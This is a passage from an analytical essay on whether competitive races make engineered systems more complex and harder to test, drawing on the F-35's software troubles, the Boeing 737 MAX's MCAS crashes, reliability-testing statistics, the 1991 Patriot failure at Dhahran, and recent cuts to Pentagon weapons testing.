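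Many of these capabilities need new computers, memory and cockpit displays, known together as Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3). *F-35 Lightning II*, an assessment for fiscal year 2025 by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), describes the first TR-3 software as a "rehost", meaning it was supposed to run existing functions on new hardware. But test pilots found that the software did not start up reliably, which GAO attributes to flaws in both software and hardware. To make the aircraft more stable, the programme disabled some combat functions that older F-35s already had. By the end of September 2025, the American services had received 158 aircraft with TR-3, none of them ready for combat.

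The software for the older computers also became harder to finish, as DOT&E's figures for its last three versions show:

| Software version | Iterations planned | Iterations needed | Time from first test flight to release | All planned functions delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | 13 months | Yes |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | 13 months | No |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | More than 45 months | No |

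During fiscal year 2025, the testers filed 17 deficiency reports on 30R08, six of them in the most severe category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E takes this as a sign that the developers did not do enough integration testing (checking parts together) or regression testing (repeating old tests after a change). This is the clearest evidence from the F-35 that changing one part of the software can cause faults in another, but it does not show how many of the faults came from unforeseen interactions and how many from ordinary programming errors. DOT&E also notes that the most recent version is more stable.

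Because of this instability, pilots may have to reset the aircraft's mission systems in flight, which DOT&E warns could have severe consequences in combat. Such a reset is a partial, temporary loss of control in the sense introduced earlier. Nobody knows exactly how often this happens, because the maintenance system does not record resets automatically and pilots have tended not to report them.

The share of time in which F-35s could perform all their missions also fell, from 38 per cent in fiscal year 2021 to 25 per cent in 2025, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). Air Force officials attributed the latest fall partly to software delays that left new aircraft unready, and partly to scarce parts and corrosion. The programme office listed "high technical complexity due to continuous development" as one of six problems. Several configurations of the aircraft are in service, each with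 different needs for parts and maintenance. Most of the other problems were more ordinary, such as too few spares and too little repair capacity.

Air Force officers who have used the aircraft in war are much happier with it. In Military Times' *F-35 proved combat readiness during Middle East deployments, Air Force officials say* (2026), Major General Brian Laidlaw says that "when properly resourced" the F-35 kept up high readiness rates through long periods of intense combat. His account and GAO's can both be true, because GAO's figures cover the whole fleet, including aircraft at home, and an air force can give the units it sends to war the best aircraft and priority for spare parts. Laidlaw's service flies the F-35, so he is not a neutral judge, but the combat record is good evidence that a complicated aircraft with unfinished software can still do its job.

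### Who asked for the functions

Rivalry with other states clearly had some influence on the F-35. The Defense Department intends the Block 4 upgrade to help the aircraft deal with threats that have emerged since the department set the original requirements in 2000, such as other countries' newer missiles and aircraft.

But much of the variety has other causes. The Air Force wanted an aircraft for ordinary runways, the Marine Corps one that could land vertically, and the Navy one for its carriers. The Pentagon chose to meet all three demands with versions of one design, largely to save money. Seven partner countries also take part, and when officials cut back Block 4, they asked the services and the partners for their priorities. Programme officials say changes are harder because the participants share costs under nearly 100 rules, which a rival's progress does not explain.

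The government's tolerance of delay in the programme also suggests that it did not believe it was in a race where every month counted. In 2024, Lockheed Martin delivered all 110 of its aircraft late, by an average of 238 days. One of its contracts let the company collect part of a punctuality bonus for aircraft that arrived up to 60 days late.

During the recent fighting, the pressure on the services seemed closer to that of a race. Military Times reports they needed new weapons for the F-35's unexpected missions and certified them far faster than the months or years this takes in peacetime. Laidlaw hopes this will become a template. It is too early to know whether weapons added so quickly will interact badly with the rest of the aircraft.

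The F-35 is therefore better evidence that added functions make a system harder to predict than that rivals cause the additions. Foreign threats help explain why the upgrades keep coming, while the services, partners and managers explain much of why they are so hard to carry out. In the notation used earlier, c is high for the F-35, but only a modest part of it is due to r. The variety is likely to last. In October 2026, Lockheed Martin's *New Framework Agreement for Multiyear F-35 Production and Sustainment* (2026) announced a plan to build 850 more American aircraft over ten years, subject to Congress's approval. Some of them will probably leave the factory before Block 4 is complete.

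### Keeping functions apart

Engineers have long known about the problem of combinations, and they usually address it by dividing a system into modules. Herbert Simon argued in "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962) that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that parts interact strongly within a subsystem and only weakly between subsystems. In 1972, David Parnas gave programmers the rule that each module should hide a decision that is likely to change, such as how it stores its data, and that other modules should use it only through a fixed interface. A programmer can then change the hidden part without having to understand or alter the rest.

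Dividing a system into independent modules can greatly reduce the number of combinations engineers have to check. Suppose a system has 20 functions, each either on or off, and engineers divide them into four independent modules of five. Each module has 2^5 = 32 combinations, so the engineers have 128 to check instead of 1,048,576. Adding another function to one of the modules adds 32 combinations, whereas adding it to the undivided system would add over a million. If a hidden link connects two of the modules, the engineers have to check those two together, and the total rises to 1,024 + 32 + 32 = 1,088. If all four modules depend on the same power supply, and its load depends on which functions are running, the engineers may have to check all 1,048,576 combinations again.

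Research from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a second reason for optimism. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) reported that combinations of relatively few conditions had triggered software failures in a variety of fields. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives the example of a failure that occurred when an altitude setting was at 0 metres and the flow volume was below 2.2 litres a minute. Testing every altitude at a normal flow, and then every flow at a normal altitude, would have missed this failure, but testing all pairs of settings would have found it.

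According to the "interaction rule" in *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2016), one or two factors cause most failures, and three or more cause progressively fewer. NIST's *Our Research Program* states that all or nearly all of the failures in thousands of reports involved six factors or fewer. The maximum for medical devices was four factors.

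Testing every pair or small group of functions takes far fewer tests than testing all 2^n combinations of n on/off functions, because each test sets all the functions at once and so checks many groups. Twenty on/off functions have 1,048,576 combinations. Each test checks one setting of all 190 pairs, and eight well-chosen tests are enough to cover all four settings of every pair. Fewer than 1,000 tests are enough to cover every setting of every group of six functions.

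Testing all pairs does not find every fault, however. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) cite studies in which it could find between 50 and 97 per cent of faults. The method also requires a list of the factors that matter and a way to know the correct result of each test. If a factor is left off the list, the tests can miss faults that involve it. A single number was enough to trigger the fatal fault in Ariane 5's guidance software, but a test that did not include the new rocket's trajectory would have missed it.

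Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo make an exception for software whose behaviour depends on complex sequences of events. Twenty functions can be switched on one after another in about 2.4 billion billion different orders. Some faults also depend on indirect factors, such as timing or what else the computer is doing. Programmers call these faults Mandelbugs, after the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, because their causes can seem chaotic. In *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures*, Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016) found that Mandelbugs seem to involve more interacting factors than other faults. Combinatorial testing can still find them with high assurance, but only if the indirect factors are present during the test.

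The limit of six is also uncertain because failure reports include only failures that have happened and been explained. A failure that requires eight unusual conditions at once may not occur for decades, and investigators may not find its cause when it does. NIST's findings are therefore strong evidence about ordinary software failures but weaker evidence about the rare accidents that concern people worried about loss of control.

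### When modules fail, and what a race does to them

Modules fail to contain interactions when the interface leaves something out. A software interface may specify what data a module accepts, but not how much heat it produces or how long it may take. Physical products are especially prone to this because their parts share limited weight, space, power and cooling, even if the design diagram shows them as separate. A designer can leave a margin for each module, but margins make the product heavier or slower. Designers of fighter aircraft are strongly tempted to use up these margins, because any spare weight or space could be put to use.

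Competition makes this temptation stronger. Good interfaces take time to design, and much of the benefit comes years later, when programmers can change one part without breaking the others. Buyers notice a new function immediately, but they don't see the faults that a clean interface prevents. A company that expects to lose its market within months has little reason to do work that will save it time in three years. It is likely to connect the new function directly to whatever already works, and its programmers will have to deal with that connection in every later version. Lehman's exception then does not apply, because nobody does the work that would keep complexity down.

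Competition can also have the opposite effect. In *Design Rules* (2000), the economists Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark traced the growth of the computer industry to modularity, particularly in IBM's System/360 family of the 1960s. IBM set common rules that let its machines share software and equipment. Teams could then improve separate parts at the same time, and other companies soon began to make disk drives and other equipment that plugged into IBM's machines. Modularity helped these companies compete, and the competition encouraged them to make better modules.

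The difference depends mostly on how long the contest lasts. Over many product generations, modules help a company move faster, so it has a commercial reason to invest in them. In a sprint to one decisive release, the company may not benefit from that investment before somebody wins. Leveson credits nuclear command systems with conservative engineering, which suggests that even intense rivals can keep critical functions simple and separate if their engineers are allowed to insist on it. The complexity that a race adds, dc/dr, therefore depends on how far ahead the competitors plan, and it could be negative.

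### Complexity that nobody designed

All of this applies when somebody has written down what the system should do and divided the work into functions. A neural network, the kind of software behind modern AI, is made differently. It contains adjustable numbers called weights, hundreds of billions or more in the biggest models. Engineers choose the network's general structure, feed it examples, and use an automatic procedure to adjust the weights a little at a time until its outputs improve. They write the training procedure but not the rules that the trained network ends up following.

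An F-35 engineer can at least list the 66 planned capabilities and ask which of them share a computer, but the developer of a language model has no such list and discovers much of what the model can do by trying it. The same weights contribute to translating a poem, writing a program and answering a medical question. Researchers can trace some of a network's behaviour to patterns inside it, but they are far from a full inventory.

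Modularity also helps less with neural networks. Engineers can put a network inside a module and restrict what it sends to the rest of the system, but there are usually no reliable boundaries between skills inside the network. Training the network further to improve one skill may weaken another that depends on the same weights, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The F-35's testers also found functions that had stopped working after a change, but programmers could look for the lines of code responsible. In a network, the change may consist of tiny adjustments to billions of numbers.

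NIST's method is hard to apply when testers can't list the relevant factors or specify the correct answer for each test. For example, a network that reads handwritten digits from pictures of 28 by 28 black or white pixels has 784 on/off inputs and about 10^236 possible pictures. A tester could cover every pair of pixels with very few pictures, but nearly all of them would look like random specks. The factors that matter include slanted strokes and unclosed loops, and nobody can list them all. Nobody can fully specify what counts as a seven either, which is why people train networks for such tasks instead of writing the rules themselves. Testers can measure how often a network is right on a sample of pictures, but this is weak evidence of how it will handle pictures unlike those in the sample.

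Learned systems are better in some respects. A network can replace thousands of hand-written rules that would have interacted in unplanned ways, and small changes to its weights often make little difference to its output. For many tasks, it is also more accurate than anything programmers have written. But it changes how competition can add complexity. Lockheed Martin's engineers have to build each new function, and somebody has to request it and pay for it. An AI developer that trains a larger model on more data can get new capabilities that nobody requested, and may discover some of them only after customers have started using the model.

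## The Boeing 737 MAX and the competition with Airbus

A single added function can bring down an aircraft if nobody examines how it affects the rest of the machine. Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to match a new airliner from its European rival Airbus, and added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people.

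The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), based on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, so its judgements about motives deserve more caution than the emails and minutes it quotes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is a useful check because nine foreign aviation authorities worked on it with NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator.

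### New engines on an old aircraft

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with engines that promised up to 15 per cent better fuel efficiency. The next month, James Albaugh, the head of Boeing's airliner division, told employees he did not think Boeing would respond by putting new engines on the 737. He preferred to build a new small aircraft that might appear towards the end of the decade.

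American Airlines had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years. In the spring of 2011, its chief executive reportedly called his counterpart at Boeing to warn him that American was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. In July, American ordered 260 aircraft from the A320 family, half of them A320neos. It also promised to buy 100 re-engined 737s, which Boeing had not yet formally decided to make. Boeing announced the re-engined model, the 737 MAX, in August, with commitments for 496 aircraft.

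Boeing's plans are on record from both before and after Airbus's move, which is rare. Albaugh changed his mind because Boeing might lose a major customer, not because of Airbus's announcement alone. One analyst estimated that a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion and re-engining the 737 about $3 billion. The House committee found that Boeing also believed it didn't have time to design a new one.

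### Why the aircraft needed MCAS

Boeing designed the 737 in the 1960s to sit low, because ground crews often lifted luggage into the hold by hand. The engines on the model before the MAX cleared the ground by only 17 inches (43 centimetres). To fit larger engines on the MAX, engineers mounted them further forward and higher up, and lengthened the nose gear by about 8 inches.

This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too high, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift. On the MAX, engine thrust at a high angle could push the nose up even further. In a tight turn that the FAA requires as a test, pilots also felt the control column's resistance weaken as they pulled it back, though the rules require it to increase smoothly.

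Engineers first considered small metal vanes on the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so they chose software called MCAS. When a sensor near the nose indicated a high angle of attack, MCAS would turn the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) gives the purpose of MCAS as keeping the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

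The first version of MCAS, the MAX's automatic stabiliser software, could turn the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when the aircraft had both a high angle of attack and a high G-force, as in a tight turn. Then test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016, the programme's leaders approved a version that worked at low speed and could turn the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. A slow aircraft does not produce a high G-force, so engineers removed that condition, which had also served as a check on the angle sensor.

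Each MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one per flight. The sensors stick out of the fuselage, where birds and jetways can hit them, and a Bloomberg analysis counted at least 140 cases of damage on American aircraft since the early 1990s. MCAS could also activate again after a pilot had corrected it. Each activation could turn the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, so two in a row without correction could turn it by 5 degrees.

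Boeing had already built a more cautious MCAS for the KC-46, an air force refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the column. The dangerous features of the MAX version were therefore avoidable.

### Keeping pilots out of the simulator

Airlines wanted pilots who flew the older 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator sessions, which are expensive. Boeing made this a design objective and aimed for no more than 16 hours of training that pilots could do on a computer. It agreed to take $1 million off the price of each aircraft for Southwest Airlines, its first American customer for the MAX, if pilots needed simulator training.

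In 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. They noted in their minutes that emphasising it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to present it to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system, which also moves the stabiliser. Boeing denies hiding MCAS and points out that it repeatedly told the FAA about the system by name and called it new. The minutes do not contradict this, but they show that Boeing's wish to avoid training influenced how much attention it drew to MCAS.

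On the morning of 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved the stronger version of MCAS. About three hours later, the 737's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the stronger version, and the House committee could not establish whether the pilot knew.

Boeing left other functions off the aircraft with the same aim. Most airliners certified since 1982 have a central alerting system that helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first. Boeing persuaded the FAA that fitting one to the MAX would be impractical, after an internal presentation had warned of cost, delay and extra training. Managers also rejected an engineer's request for a computed airspeed that pilots could compare with the measured one. Competition with Airbus therefore led Boeing to add a function that made the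 MAX feel like its predecessor and to leave out two that might have helped a crew understand a fault.

### The two flights

The day before the first crash, a mechanic for the Indonesian airline Lion Air fitted a refurbished angle sensor to one of its MAXs. On the next flight, the sensor's false readings caused MCAS to push the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the spare seat recognised what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log, but not the stabiliser's movement or the use of the switches.

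The same aircraft left Jakarta the next morning as flight 610, with 189 people on board. The control column shook to warn of a stall that was not happening, and the displays showed false speeds and altitudes. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down, and it did so more than 20 times while the pilots struggled to raise the nose. The aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after take-off. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), a summary of the Indonesian investigators' findings, attributes the loss of control to a faulty sensor that was the only source of data for MCAS, an undisclosed system.

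An alert should have warned the crew that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but it did not work on most MAXs. Boeing kept delivering the planes after learning of the fault.

Boeing and the FAA issued instructions to pilots in early November that did not mention MCAS. Boeing named it in a message to airlines on 10 November, 12 days after the crash. It was still working on new software four months later, when an angle sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. The Ethiopian investigators reported that the crew used the cut-out switches about 35 seconds after MCAS first activated. They then had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, but at the aircraft's high speed the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off,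 killing all 157 people on board.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in about four seconds. MCAS turned the stabiliser by roughly 0.27 degrees a second, so it would move about 1 degree before a pilot responded in four seconds, and the full 2.5 degrees if the pilot took ten. In a simulator in 2012, more than three years before Boeing made MCAS stronger, a Boeing test pilot took over ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing cited this result in internal documents from 2015 onwards but never told the FAA, which had no rule requiring it to.

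### Crews, regulators and money

Some critics blamed the pilots. The crew on the Lion Air plane's previous flight survived the same fault, which shows that people could recover from it, although they had a third pilot who was free to watch and think. When Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, American and French investigators objected that it paid too little attention to the crew's performance. The American National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed that MCAS was part of the cause, but thought the crew could have recovered by managing the emergency properly with existing procedures. The crew's performance may explain why the fault led to a crash on that flight, but not why one broken sensor on each plane put both in such danger. Both crews fought MCAS, so the crashes were not cases of automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output unchecked.

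The FAA lets some Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to the company. In a Boeing survey that year, 39 per cent of respondents in this role reported "undue pressure". But the FAA kept the stabiliser's safety analysis, one of the main documents on MCAS, for itself until December 2016, and delegated the final approval only after accepting the analysis. So delegation only partly explains why the FAA missed the danger.

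The better-supported explanation is that Boeing did not update its safety documents. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the certification plans and a preliminary safety assessment did not describe the expansion of MCAS to low speeds. The information the FAA did receive went to separate groups in fragments. The FAA process produced 88 "issue papers" on features of the MAX, but none was specifically about MCAS. The reviewers thought a paper on MCAS would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the hinged surface that pilots move with the control column.

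Competition is still part of the cause under this explanation, because the plan to play down MCAS came from the training objective, which Boeing had adopted to sell aircraft. But competition from the A320neo cannot account for all of the weaknesses in certification. After battery fires on Boeing's 787 in 2013, the NTSB found similar weaknesses in that aircraft's certification, including flawed safety assumptions and poor oversight.

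Airbus's lead limited the time Boeing had, but Boeing itself chose to economise. To meet cost targets, the programme cut 2,000 hours from the repeated testing of the aircraft's electronics in 2012. Managers also kept a countdown clock in a conference room. Boeing was not short of money. Between 2013 and 2019, it spent $43.1 billion on buying back its own shares, more than four times the estimated cost of developing a new aircraft.

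### Before the aircraft flew again

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020. According to Boeing, the new version of MCAS activates only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column. Boeing also described MCAS in the manuals. In January 2020 it gave up its aim of avoiding simulator training for MAX pilots, which had influenced many of its earlier decisions, and recommended the training.

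In December 2022, Congress let Boeing keep the old alerting arrangement on the two remaining MAX versions by exempting them from a deadline for installing a modern system. In return, it required Boeing to add a further check on the angle of attack and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings.

The criminal case against Boeing ended without a trial. In a 2021 settlement, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS after learning in November 2016 that the system could operate at low speeds. A jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022. In November 2025, a judge dismissed the case against Boeing at the government's request.

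### Whether this was complexity

MCAS seems a poor example of complexity, because it did only one thing and a single faulty part could make it do that at the wrong time. Boeing's engineers asked about this risk. In December 2015, one asked whether they were "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". When another asked in June 2016 what would happen if the sensor was faulty, a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. The mistake suggests that even people working on the aircraft did not understand a fairly simple function.

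Later that month, engineers met to consider a false reading from the sensor. They concluded that other systems would also react, that the effect of MCAS was "small in comparison", and that no redesign was necessary. They had compared the effects of the fault with one another, but a crew would have to deal with all of them at once. The NTSB found the same omission in Boeing's simulator tests, which triggered MCAS without the false sensor reading that would activate it in flight. The test pilots therefore did not also face a shaking control column and conflicting airspeed readings.

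The combined effects of the false reading were a case of interactive complexity, but they were simple enough to analyse. The danger required only three conditions: a high reading from the sensor in use, retracted flaps and the autopilot off. That is well below the maximum of six factors that NIST's researchers found in ordinary software failures. A test that included the faulty sensor could have shown the danger.

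The certification rules did not require anyone to look for combinations of changes across the whole aircraft. Boeing had listed 201 significant changes from the previous model, which form 20,100 pairs. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA's process worked for separate changes but did not adequately cover their cumulative effects. Experts told a committee set up by the Department of Transportation that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer, but a Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect".

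A new aircraft would probably have contained more software than the MAX, and it could have had faults too, as the 787 did. But its designers could have left room for the larger engines and would not have had to make it behave like an older 737. Without pressure from Airbus, Boeing might well have built an aircraft with more functions and avoided this failure. The case supports the argument that competition adds interactive complexity, but here the complexity came from adding a new function to an old design without studying the two together.

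## Why testing falls behind

Boeing's engineers did consider what a faulty sensor would do to MCAS, but faults that nobody suspects are harder to find. Testers usually look for them by running a system for a long time in realistic conditions. If it never fails, they can calculate how reliable it is likely to be, though the figure is often lower than they hoped.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a system has the same small probability p of failing in every hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For example, 3,000 hours without a failure give a bound of one failure in 1,000 hours, and although the system may be far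 more reliable than that, the test cannot show it.

Civil airliners have to meet a much higher standard. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of such a failure over 30 years, so the requirement is not excessive. But to support that rate by testing alone, engineers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy running continuously.

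In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) reached a similar conclusion by calculating how long testers would have to wait to see one failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

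Testers can also repair the faults they find, but each repair tends to help less than the last because the faults that cause the most failures usually appear first. Littlewood and Strigini found that testers of one military command system had to increase the total running time nearly 12-fold to increase the average time between failures 3.6-fold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A program with 5,000 such faults would fail about once a year, and repairing any one of them would make almost no difference.

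Engineers can also gain confidence in a bridge by loading it with more weight than it will ever carry and inferring that it will hold under less. This rarely works with software, which usually fails because of particular combinations of events rather than too much load. The 3/n rule is the same for simple and complicated systems, but engineers who understand a simple system have reasons to trust it beyond a test without failures.

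### Ninety days before a release

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a new product day and night for 90 days, and none fails. That is 2.16 million hours of testing, which puts an upper bound of about 1.4 failures per million hours on the failure rate. The table compares this with shorter and longer tests.

| Time for which 1,000 copies run without a failure | Total hours | Upper bound, failures per million hours |
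|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 168,000 | 18 |
| 30 days | 720,000 | 4.2 |
| 90 days | 2.16 million | 1.4 |
| 10 years | 88 million | 0.034 |
| 342 years | 3 billion | 0.001 |

If a rival's launch makes the company stop testing after 30 days, the bound triples and the company is more likely to miss real faults. A fault that causes one failure per million hours has an 88 per cent chance of appearing during 90 days of testing, but only a 51 per cent chance in 30.

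Competition explains why companies miss faults that another month or two of testing would have revealed, but it makes almost no difference for much rarer faults. A fault that causes one failure per billion hours has a 0.2 per cent chance of appearing in 90 days of testing and a 0.07 per cent chance in 30. Even after ten years of testing, a monopolist's upper bound on the failure rate would be 34 times too high for an airliner.

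Frequent changes weaken the evidence even more. Suppose that on day 80 the company adds a function its rival has just announced. Strictly speaking, only the last ten days of testing apply to the product customers will get, and the bound rises to 12.5 failures per million hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how bad it may be. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the changed software for a long time without a failure.

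Much of the evidence from the first 80 days would still count if the new function sat in a module that could not affect the rest. But if the function shares memory or power with others, nobody can easily say how much of that evidence still applies. A company that releases a new version every few weeks, with functions that interact, may never have good evidence about the version on sale.

### Testing without the enemy

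These calculations also assume that the test resembles real use. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and nobody knows how to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

In war, an enemy tries to do something unexpected. Danzig told Breaking Defense that developers of self-driving cars can test them extensively on public roads, whereas military testers cannot fully replicate what an enemy will do. Armed forces have to discover some enemy tactics in battle. Even the things testers control, such as software settings, may differ between tests and real use. *Machine Failing* cites work by Rebecca Slayton showing that missile defences need very different settings in field tests than in real use.

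An enemy also gives the armed forces a reason to accept more complexity. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones. Protection against the enemy depends largely on sophisticated technology, while preventing the system's own faults from causing harm calls for simple, conservative designs. Their observation directly supports the idea that rivalry adds complexity, but they give no data for it.

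### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. An American Patriot missile battery assigned to defend the air base there did not fire.

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the battery's clock. The computer, a 1970s design, counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count using only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The converted time was therefore slightly wrong, and the error grew the longer the computer stayed on.

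The radar used the time to predict where a Scud would appear next, and ignored everything outside a small area around that point. After 8 hours of running, the area was 55 metres out of place. After about 20 hours, it was 137 metres out and no longer contained the missile. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its area was 687 metres out of place.

Patriot's designers expected it to defend against aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, and to move every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf, crews left it in one place to defend against Scuds, which flew more than twice as fast as its original targets. After 20 hours of continuous running, the radar would lose its target, and no number of tests based on the original plan could have revealed this. A thousand eight-hour tests would have given 8,000 hours without this failure, and the 3/n rule would have given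 a bound of about one failure in 2,700 hours. The rule fails here because it assumes a constant failure rate. When the rate changes over time, Butler and Finelli warn, testers have to examine the system at each stage of its running time, which takes even longer.

Two weeks before the attack, on 11 February, the Army's Patriot project office received data from Israeli crews showing that the radar's tracking area had shifted by 20 per cent after 8 hours. The office released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later, it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Officials thought nobody would run a battery long enough for it to miss its targets, and they did not use the Israeli data to work out when that would happen. A simple calculation would have shown that the shift would reach 50 per cent after 20 hours, at which point the Patriot could no longer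 track a Scud.

Crews could have removed the error by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials told GAO that arranging wartime transport took time. *Machine Failing* argues instead that the upgrade did not get priority because specialists doubted that operators would run the computer for so long. Both explanations could be true, and an accurate warning would have helped either way.

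*Machine Failing* also argues that this was not a "normal" accident, Perrow's term for one that arises when several failures interact unexpectedly in a complex, tightly coupled system. The cause was well understood and a repair existed. This counts against using Dhahran as an example of a system too complex for its makers to control. One inaccurate number caused the failure, and anyone with the Israeli data could have predicted it. By then, the Army needed to deliver the correction faster and tell crews to restart the computer twice a day, rather than spend more time testing.

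Complexity played a smaller part. American commanders had portable data recorders but chose not to use them, because they were unsure how the two machines would interact and believed the recorders might unexpectedly shut the Patriot down. They therefore went without the information the Israelis were collecting. The Army also modified the software six times during the conflict, and crews had to shut a battery down for an hour or two to install each new version. The war caused this haste, rather than a race to build a better weapon, but it likewise left less time for testing.

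### Testing as an obstacle

Officials who want faster military testing can point out that soldiers are in danger while they wait for better equipment, as they were at Dhahran. In May 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, leaving it with 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and no contractor support. According to his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that affected the department's ability to deploy the best systems rapidly. Hegseth expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

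The memo mentions speed but no rival. A department statement quoted in MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* comes a little closer to mentioning one by including deterrence among the aims.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173, according to GAO figures quoted in an August 2026 letter from members of Congress (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). GAO mentions several factors behind the decision to remove programmes, so the staff cuts may not account for all the removals.

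The office had limited influence over some of the fastest programmes. The Pentagon's quick route for prototypes and urgent equipment, called the middle tier of acquisition, falls outside the office's formal mandate, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). In February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on this route were on the oversight list. GAO reported a concern that the armed services might be using the route to avoid operational testing.

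Warren and another Democrat, Representative Donald Norcross, had called the cuts "dangerous" in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). In the August letter, the signatories complain that the department still had not provided any analysis to justify the cuts, and object that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July. Without those reports, outsiders would know much less about problems like the F-35's unstable software. The signatories are political opponents of Hegseth, but GAO is not, and it too warned that troops might receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

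Competition is much more prominent in the AI strategy that Hegseth issued in January 2026, after the Pentagon began calling itself the Department of War. The memo by the Department of War (2026) has the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the strategy creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI, unless the requirement is in law. Emil Michael, who runs the department's research and engineering, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era" and promised to match the pace of the American AI industry, whose companies are themselves racing one another.

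In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth included test and evaluation among the areas where the War Department now treats barriers as "operational risks". He therefore counts delays caused by testing as a danger, as well as the faults that testing might find.

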